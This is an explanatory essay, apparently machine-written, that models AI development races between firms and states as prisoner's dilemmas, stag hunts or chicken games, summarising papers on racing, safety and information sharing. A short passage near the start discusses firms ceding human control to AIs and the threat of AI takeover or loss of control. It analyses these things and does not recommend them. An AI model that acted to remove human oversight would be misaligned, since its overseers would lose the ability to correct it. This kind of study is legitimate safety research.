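Kulveit expects companies to do better than individuals even if both have equally capable AI representatives, because a company's AIs can share information and work toward one goal, while individuals' AIs serve people who want different things. He thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He offers this as a best guess, and says there is still no theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining.

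Kulveit's post combines two problems. The first is that a person with a weak representative may lose to a company with a strong one. This can happen without a social dilemma, and better advice would help that person. The second is that individuals struggle to act together, which is a social dilemma, so giving better advice to each one separately may not help.

### Does keeping humans in charge cost a firm once or permanently?

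Another participant in the discussion imagined two teams of humans and AIs. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other makes the same request, but on the condition that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt answered that, if alignment is solved, the second team's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way and defer to its humans only about what to do with the resources eventually. The condition would then put the team at almost no disadvantage. If alignment isn't solved, the team might spend an extra month on safety. Greenblatt supposed that the team was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that the month's work had a 50 percent chance of success. The team would then win with its humans in charge one time in six,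 instead of one time in two. That is a large loss, but the team suffers it only once, whereas Greenblatt suspected that the other participant expected a loss that never ends.

A yearly loss matters much more over time than a one-time loss. Suppose two firms start out equal and one keeps humans in charge. If this shrinks it by 10 percent once and both firms then grow at the same rate, it keeps 47 percent of their combined size indefinitely. If it instead falls 5 percent further behind its rival every year, its share is 37 percent after ten years and 7 percent after fifty.

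If keeping control means a small, one-time loss, a loyal advisor to owners who value control would recommend keeping it, whatever the rival did. If the loss is permanent, owners who keep control may end up controlling a firm that no longer matters. Their advisor might then recommend giving up control for the profits, even if all the owners would prefer that nobody gave it up.

Which case applies depends partly on what "in charge" means. The participant who proposed the two teams argued that waiting hours or weeks for humans to deliberate would be ruinous once AIs could do the same work in seconds. He or she also argued that checking whether AIs are trustworthy would stay expensive even if they were. A firm would bear those costs again with every decision and every new system. Greenblatt was content for AIs to make the decisions, as long as humans ultimately chose how to spend the profits.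 That kind of control might cost a firm very little if its owners can tell whether they still have it.

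## Which game is an AI race? Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a loyal advisor can recommend racing without predicting what the rival will do. But many people who model AI races think the payoffs are ordered differently. In a stag hunt, each player does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to race or to hold back, and in chicken by making the opposite choice. Honest advice in these two games therefore depends on a forecast of what the rival will do.

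The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who speed toward each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both crash. The table gives one player's payoff in each outcome, and only payoffs in the same row can be compared.

| | Both restrain | Lone defector | Lone restrainer | Both defect |
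|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Chicken** | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

### How the advice depends on the forecast

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so an honest advisor recommends restraint only if *p* is above 2/3. In chicken, restraint is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, and defecting is worth 7*p*, so the advisor recommends restraint only if *p* is below 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

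Trust therefore has opposite effects in the stag hunt and in chicken. If both players' advisors put *p* at 60 percent in the stag hunt, restraint is worth 2.4 and defection 2.6, so both advisors recommend defection and each player gets 2. At 70 percent, both recommend restraint and each player gets 4. In chicken, if both advisors put *p* at 70 percent, they recommend defection and each player gets 0, the worst outcome in the game.

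In the stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, so accurate forecasts can sustain either. In chicken, unless the players choose at random, one defects and the other shows restraint in equilibrium. The defector gets 7, more than it would get from mutual restraint, so it doesn't want to change the outcome.

### What a second project adds to the danger

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a simple game to determine whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. A player gains 1 by starting. A single project does expected damage *r* to both players, whoever starts it.

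Which game an AI race is depends on how much damage a second project adds. Let this be *mr*, where *r* is the damage from the first project, so the second doubles the damage if *m* = 1 and adds none if *m* = 0. Racing then gains a player 1 − *r* if the rival holds back and 1 − *mr* if the rival races. Conitzer analyzes *m* = 1 and *m* = 0, and thinks the truth is probably in between. The same formulas cover other values of *m*.

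| | *m* = 0 | *m* = ½ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***r* = 0.4** | Both gain by racing | Both gain by racing | Both gain by racing | Prisoner's dilemma |
| ***r* = 0.8** | Both gain by racing | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| ***r* = 1.5** | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant | Restraint is dominant |

Chicken arises only if *m* is above 1, meaning the second project does more harm than the first. This might be true if a war would break out only when two states raced neck and neck.

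Conitzer illustrates *m* = 0 with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. With *r* = 1.5, an advisor would recommend going without candles only if the neighbor is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, since lighting no candles seems the natural default. The best explanation Conitzer can think of is that the tenants always used to light tiny, harmless candles and, out of habit, still expect each other to light candles now that the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to race because they raced when their systems were less dangerous.

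A race can become a dilemma as risk accumulates, even if both players earn more at first by cutting corners. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who cut corners earn 2 each per round, and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, careful players can expect 59 each, while players who cut corners can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Cutting corners is dominant in every round, but once the chance of disaster is above 13 percent, both players would do better if they were both careful.

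### Why states might be in a stag hunt

In Conitzer's game, both players can get the benefit of racing. If they compete for a single prize instead, neither gains when both speed up equally. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets *B*. At equal speeds, each wins half the time. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

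A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in a stag hunt, because a country whose rival is already accelerating suffers that loss anyway and does better by accelerating too. Suppose *A* − *B* is 100 and *x* is 0.2, which makes the gain 30. If *c* is 20, a loyal advisor recommends accelerating whatever the rival does. If *c* is 40, it recommends restraint if the rival is more than 75 percent likely to show restraint too.

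Those who favor racing usually argue that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise its payoffs in three steps.

| | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Racing is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
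| **Winning is worth less** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooperation is worth more** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Their first change reflects several risks that haste makes worse, including misuse, preventive war and a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Technical work on AI's goals would address only the last, and a race leaves less time for that work, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study systems at each level of ability. The second change reflects doubts that the winner could dominate its rivals, who might steal its models or sabotage its data centers. The third reflects the benefits of working together on safety.

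Only the third change produces a stag hunt. The first just makes the prisoner's dilemma worse. After the second, racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that restrains, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so an advisor with any doubt about the rival would recommend racing. After the third, the advisor would recommend restraint if *p* is above 1/3. So someone who accepts that racing is dangerous and that winning is overrated can still favor racing if they expect little from cooperation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the added danger only when both sides race. Some of that danger would also exist if one side raced alone, and subtracting it there too would strengthen their case.

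They also argue that each side's choice affects the other's, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race. They don't take a position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, since they think no rival is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That would be a reason for the United States to hold back in a stag hunt, but it would not change the advice to race in a prisoner's dilemma.

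### How much trust a stag hunt requires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would give one state military dominance, is also a reason not to race. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. If the state lost control of such a powerful system, the system could destroy it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overthrow the state's democracy.

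Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. Their payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint dominant, but their text describes a stag hunt. Given the payoffs in the text, an advisor would recommend restraint if the probability *p* that the other state restrains is above 1/9. They infer that even very imperfect inspections could make restraint worthwhile, and they think the data centers needed for superintelligence would be hard to hide.

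In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad. Racing is then half as risky as restraint, so a loyal advisor recommends racing. The advisor would recommend restraint only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back. Mutual restraint is safest in both examples, but the trust it requires differs by a factor of eight.

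### Different advice for leaders and laggards

Most of these models treat the two sides as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Pausing makes a state less likely to finish first. The paper assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

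Their formulas show how the game changes with how bad it would be to lose control. Suppose the winner takes everything and success depends closely on ability (their uncertainty parameter is 0.1). Two evenly matched states are then in a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

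Now suppose that one state would win 90 percent of the time if both moved at the same speed, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Equally loyal advisors would therefore give the two states opposite advice. As in chicken, one side races and the other holds back, but the leader isn't backing down from a threat, since it would pause even if it expected the laggard to pause too.

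### Companies that race, and companies that wait

Companies can end up racing to build something that none of them would want to build if the others didn't. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it safely, that a catastrophe costs every company 20, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. The expected payoff from being first is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but a company gets −8 on average if a rival is first, so it would rather be first itself.

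Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find this pattern in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a critical size, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The model also suggests that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, as rivals do in a stag hunt. In chicken, a commitment to hold back would encourage them to race.

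Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects less from one company's restraint. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that transition. A common rule would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. These figures depend heavily on the assumed risk and starting speed.

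A company may also hold back so that a rival takes the risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it privately first. An early release wins market share. It also shows whether the system is safe, which helps the other firm judge its own similar system.

When the danger is fairly low, both firms may rush, even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes rushing together and waiting together are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and the firms rush for fear of missing out. When the danger is higher, each firm may prefer to let the other test the technology on the public. If only one firm rushes, the outcome partly resembles chicken, except that the firm that waits free-rides on the other's test. When the danger is higher still, neither firm rushes.

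Which action counts as defection in this model depends on whose interests are considered. Releasing early can give the other firm useful information while exposing everyone else to harm. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is often best that neither firm releases early, even if both doing so would raise their joint profits.

### What laboratories' words and actions reveal

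At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talked about slowing down if others did. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Between September and November, Amodei and other industry leaders called for a more measured pace in frontier AI development.

Labs would behave this way in a stag hunt, but also in a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a lab prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so it has a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Restraining alone is its worst outcome, so it also has a reason not to promise that. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the Harris School article that firms may support industry-wide rules not only out of public spirit but also because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

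Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that the race isn't chicken. In chicken, a lab that expects its rivals to race does better by holding back, but a lab might also drop such a promise to show that it won't be the one to swerve.

Statements don't bind the labs that make them, so they are weaker evidence than actions. Even in the stag hunt, a lab that plans to race has a reason to call for restraint, because it gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races. Signing an agreement is better evidence if the agreement requires a lab to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't require this. Gan points out that it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

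The fact that labs are racing also doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that many people could be building AI very fast without speed being the best selfish strategy. They may be making a mistake, and if so, an honest advisor could help a lab just by pointing it out.

We could better tell the games apart by seeing how a lab responds once it is confident what a rival will do.

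| | If a rival verifiably slows down | If a rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | The lab races | The lab races |
| **Stag hunt** | The lab slows down | The lab races |
| **Chicken** | The lab races | The lab slows down |

The left-hand column separates the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, but there will be little evidence about it until some lab verifiably slows down. Even then, a rival might follow because it hopes for cooperation later or fears new laws, so one response wouldn't show which game the labs are playing. The terms that labs ask for in an agreement would also be evidence. In a stag hunt, a lab that expects others to comply needs only enough inspection to be confident that they are. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also want penalties, because every lab would be tempted to cheat even if it were sure that no other lab would.

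Another approach is to estimate the payoffs directly. In TIME in 2023, Grace listed some of the relevant facts, including how much safety a slowdown adds, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. This last quantity is *m* in the extended version of Conitzer's game.

### How a risk estimate can change the game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be before the race becomes a stag hunt. It assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first wins if it is safe, and that everyone suffers a catastrophe if it isn't. If the rival holds back, racing stops being worthwhile once the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from winning. That threshold is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good,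 and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and mutual restraint 0. If an advisor puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That is better than mutual restraint, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the advisor puts the risk at 20 percent, racing alone is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. That is worse than mutual restraint, so they are in a stag hunt. The principal values each outcome as it did before, but it now has a reason to find out what its rival will do.

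A risk of catastrophe above 10 percent isn't enough to make restraint good advice. In this example, racing against a rival that also races raises a player's chance of winning from zero to one half. At a 20 percent risk, this is worth 0.8, so the advisor recommends restraint only if *p* is above 44 percent. At an 11 percent risk, *p* would have to be above about 90 percent. The post is right that the payoff from losing doesn't affect whether the game is a stag hunt, but it does affect how high *p* must be. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, *p* would have to be above 71 percent at a 20 percent risk.

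The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, and argues that such estimates should make an agreement possible. That depends on how they value the outcomes. One commenter pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will save them from aging might care a great deal about building it quickly. If catastrophe were only three times as bad for them as winning was good, the race would become a stag hunt at a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, rather than 10 percent.

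Both firms also have to share the estimate. Suppose one firm's advisor puts the risk at 20 percent and the other's puts it at 5 percent. Racing is then dominant for the second firm, and if the first firm's advisor knows this, it will recommend racing too, despite its higher estimate. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks: each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. An advisor that convinces only its own principal of the danger may not make that principal any less inclined to race.

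## When accurate information calms a race and when it speeds it up

Accurate information can't harm someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore it. In a game, other players may learn the same thing, or react to what one player knows, and everyone can end up worse off. Truthful advice about a race can therefore slow it down or speed it up.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) illustrates the problem with a card game that Bassan and colleagues devised. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, and then the other player guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2. If they name different colors, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player contradicts the first, and each earns $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true color,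 and each gets only $2.

Seeing the card can hurt the first player even if the second hasn't seen it. If the second player knows that the first has looked, the second's best reply is to copy the first's guess, so both get $2. If the first player looks in secret, the second still contradicts the first's guess, and the first gets $6. So looking hurts the first player only because the second knows about it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to such examples because they compare two different games. Neyman proves that once both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone learns more can't be worse off in equilibrium.

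Markets show a similar gap between private and shared knowledge. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines identical people who can trade claims to corn in two possible futures. Each person will have 200 units in the first future and 80 in the second. If only one person learned that the first future was coming, they could sell their worthless claims to corn in the second and buy another 133 units in the first. If everybody learned it, nobody would buy the worthless claims, and each person would still have 200 units.

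An announcement can do harm if people's prospects differ. Suppose one farmer's land yields only in wet years and another's only in dry years. They can insure each other by agreeing to share whatever grows, but once both know which kind of year is coming, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, unless the news also helped them produce enough extra to outweigh the lost insurance.

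An outsider with information can therefore have a lot of power over a game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call such an outsider a maven and characterize the outcomes that the maven could make the only equilibrium by passing on information. A maven who wanted the best for all the players might say nothing, but a loyal advisor serves one player and can't make that choice for the group.

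*Positive value of information in games* shows that more information is sure to be safe for everyone if a single outcome is best for all the players at once, and that this strict condition is also, in a certain sense, necessary. Mutual restraint is such an outcome in a stag hunt. The players could still end up in the bad equilibrium, but no equilibrium with less information would be better for them than the good one. The prisoner's dilemma has no outcome that is best for both players, because each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

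In a pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, shared information can't hurt both players, but it may help neither. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it. If only one player knows where the treasure is, that player can expect three quarters of it. If an AI has to give both players the same advice, each can expect half, the same as without advice.

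### A technology that may be dangerous

The two firms in the original prisoner's dilemma have both a conflict and a common interest. Suppose they don't know whether their technology is dangerous. It is dangerous with probability *q*, and in that case a firm that races lowers its own payoff by 3. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 2 | 0 |
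| **Firm races, technology is safe** | 3 | 1 |
| **Firm races, technology is dangerous** | 0 | −2 |

If the technology is safe, racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. If it is dangerous, restraint is better by 2. A firm that knows only the probability of danger, *q*, therefore has an expected gain from racing of (1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 1 − 3*q*. It races if *q* is below 1/3 and holds back if *q* is above 1/3.

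Now suppose honest advisors tell both firms whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, both restrain and get 2; otherwise, both race and get 1. Each firm's average payoff is 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*.

At *q* = 1/2, this advice lowers each firm's average payoff from 2 to 1.5. Without it, both firms would have held back out of caution, so the advice doesn't help them when the technology is dangerous, and it sets off a race when the technology is safe.

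At *q* = 1/5, the same advice raises each firm's average from 0.4 to 1.2. Without it, both firms would always race. With it, they refrain in the one case out of five in which racing would hurt them. The effect changes most sharply around *q* = 1/3. At *q* = 0.33 the advice raises the average from 0.01 to 1.33, and at *q* = 0.34 it lowers it from 2 to 1.34.

The firms can't easily avoid the harm by refusing to listen. The next table shows how one firm's average payoff at *q* = 1/2 depends on which firms have an informed advisor.

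| | Rival is uninformed | Rival is informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is uninformed** | 2 | 1 |
| **Firm is informed** | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A firm that alone knows whether the technology is dangerous restrains along with its rival if it is and races alone if it isn't, for an average payoff of 2.5. Finding out raises a firm's average payoff by 0.5 whether or not its rival also finds out, but both firms do worse when both find out than when neither does. The decision to consult an advisor is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would gain if neither could test the technology.

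This conflict does not arise at *q* = 1/5, where each firm's average rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if only one of them learns the truth. The informed firm avoids racing when racing would hurt it, and its rival does better racing alone than when both race.

All of this assumes that the firm that races bears the harm. If the loss of 3 fell on the public instead, and the firms didn't care, racing would be dominant whether or not the technology was dangerous, so no truthful information about the danger would change what either firm did. Even when the racer bears the harm, evidence changes a firm's choice only if it moves the firm's estimate of the probability of danger across 1/3. A study that lowered the estimate from 50 to 40 percent would leave both firms restraining. An advisor that served both firms might do better by revealing only part of what it knew, but an advisor loyal to one firm would have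 no reason to withhold anything from it.

### What happens when rivals learn how strong they are

Firms may also be unsure how they compare with their rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that the danger can rise as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. The race works as follows:

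- Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means total safety.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
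- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability range, *µ*, of 2. Each team then tries only to maximize its own chance of a safe win.

Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win would fall from 50 to 49 percent. Both teams therefore choose total safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

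Suppose that each team learns its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each sets its safety level at *x*/2. To see why, suppose the rival does this. Its score is then half its capability, and that score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A team that chooses safety level *s* scores *x* − *s*, which is also its probability of beating the rival. Its chance of a safe win is therefore *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2.

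A weak team therefore takes large risks, because it would hardly ever win if it were careful. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 4/3. Its safety level averages 2/3, so a disaster happens one time in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's safety level depends on its lead instead. The weaker team can drop all precautions, which makes its score equal to its capability. To stay ahead, the stronger team can't choose a safety level greater than its lead. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Total safety requires a lead of at least 1, and two random teams are that far apart only a quarter of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 5/12.

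| What each team knows | The winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | Each team's chance of a safe win |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither capability** | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| **Its own capability** | Half its capability | 33% | 33% |
| **Both capabilities** | Its lead, up to 1 | 42% | 29% |

Sharing information about capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided race safer. If the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the winner's safety level falls from 0.9 when each team knows only its own capability to 0.1 when both teams know both. If the capabilities are 1.1 and 0.1, sharing raises the winner's safety level from 0.55 to 1.

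On average, openness does more harm than good here because close races are common. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong, whereas with private capabilities it does so only if both are weak. This difference grows as capability becomes more important relative to corner-cutting. If *µ* is 10 instead of 2, the formulas in the paper give a risk of about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public information.

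With less enmity, the order can reverse. If both enmity and *µ* are 0.5, the risk is 50 percent when teams know nothing, 78 percent when they know their own capability and 67 percent when they know both. Ignorance also reduces the risk much less when many teams compete. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the risk is 60 percent when teams know nothing and 67 percent in the other two cases.

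Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A loyal advisor wouldn't leave its team in that position. In the two-team example, a team that learned its own capability while its rival kept to total safety would raise its chance of a safe win from 50 to 52 percent.

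Spying on the rival would be worth much more. If each team knows its own capability and one secretly learns the other's, the spying team can choose the highest safety level that still wins. Its chance of a safe win rises from 33 to 50 percent, while the other team's drops to 17 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, and know that they do, each has only a 29 percent chance. Spying is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like testing the dangerous technology, and loyal advisors would recommend it to both teams.

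### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the race just described, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption and find that openness is often safer than secrecy. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is zero, luck alone decides the winner. As *m* increases, the outcome depends more on the scores, and at the limit the race is the one that Armstrong and colleagues described. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

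Decisiveness matters most when rivals are close. Take two equally capable states that know they are equal, with an enmity of 1, and suppose both choose safety level *s*. Each wins half the time. A state that gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4. That is worth *s* × *mε*/4, because a win is safe only with probability *s*. The state also loses *ε*/2, because the half of races that it would have won anyway are now riskier. The gain and the loss are equal when

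*s* = 2/*m*.

If *m* is 20, the two states cut their safety level to 0.1. If *m* is 6, they choose 0.33, and if *m* is 2 or less, they keep full safety. Rivals who know they are evenly matched cut safety only if a small cut is likely to win them the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of making capabilities public. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to win. At high decisiveness the second effect is larger, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly become more careful. States that keep their capabilities secret become careful more slowly, because the races that worry them typically have a wider gap between winner and loser, so a bit more luck hardly changes who wins. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, openness is safer than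 secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

Not every kind of information makes a race safer. States that know only their own capability are never safer than states that don't know even that. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think such ignorance is unrealistic, so the practical choice is usually between secrecy and openness.

They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high near the end of a race or when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. It had also entered the war by then, so greater certainty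 wasn't the only change.

If that pattern holds, states should be open about their capabilities early in a race and more secretive later. News about the technology itself can also speed up a race by leading states to believe that effort will reliably be rewarded. Roussel and colleagues find something similar. When their uncertainty parameter is 0.1, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states would each pause, whatever the other did, once losing control was about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Raising the parameter to 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 2.2 times. An advisor could therefore turn a pause into a race by showing both states exactly what it would take to win, or turn a race into a pause by correcting exaggerated claims of certain success.

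AI companies today are somewhere between secrecy and openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models them as observing a rival's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, since companies often keep their newest systems private. Each company then knows its own current strength and its rivals' past strength. A shorter lag would bring the race closer to the public case, but it is hard to say whether that would make it safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and the answer depends on it. (Learning how strong a rival is also differs from learning whether it has stopped.)

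### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles to show how a false belief about a rival can speed up an arms race. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind and estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

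On this account, accurate information would have calmed the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the buildup by credibly revealing what it had. Khrushchev's boast couldn't do this, since it was false and he offered no proof.

The later figures fit this account less well. The United States knew by 1961 that it was well ahead, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. If fear of falling behind had been the only reason for the buildup, this knowledge should have slowed it. Perhaps it came too late to stop programs already under way, or perhaps American leaders wanted a large arsenal whatever the Soviet Union had. The history of the atomic bomb also leaves it unclear whether accurate information slows a race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu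 and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Accurate news sped up the space race. Before October 1957, the United States knew the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower made speed a low priority for the American program. The launch of Sputnik showed how far the Soviet program had advanced. Eisenhower then made the delayed Vanguard satellite project a priority again. An American satellite launch failed in December, and another put a satellite in orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

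## Who stops first? Detection delays, doubt and common knowledge

In a stag hunt where both players choose once, at the same moment, a loyal advisor recommends restraint if the rival is likely enough to show restraint too. But companies in a race can stop at any time, and each may take a while to notice that the other has stopped. Two firms that would both stop if the other did can therefore keep racing while each waits for the other to stop first.

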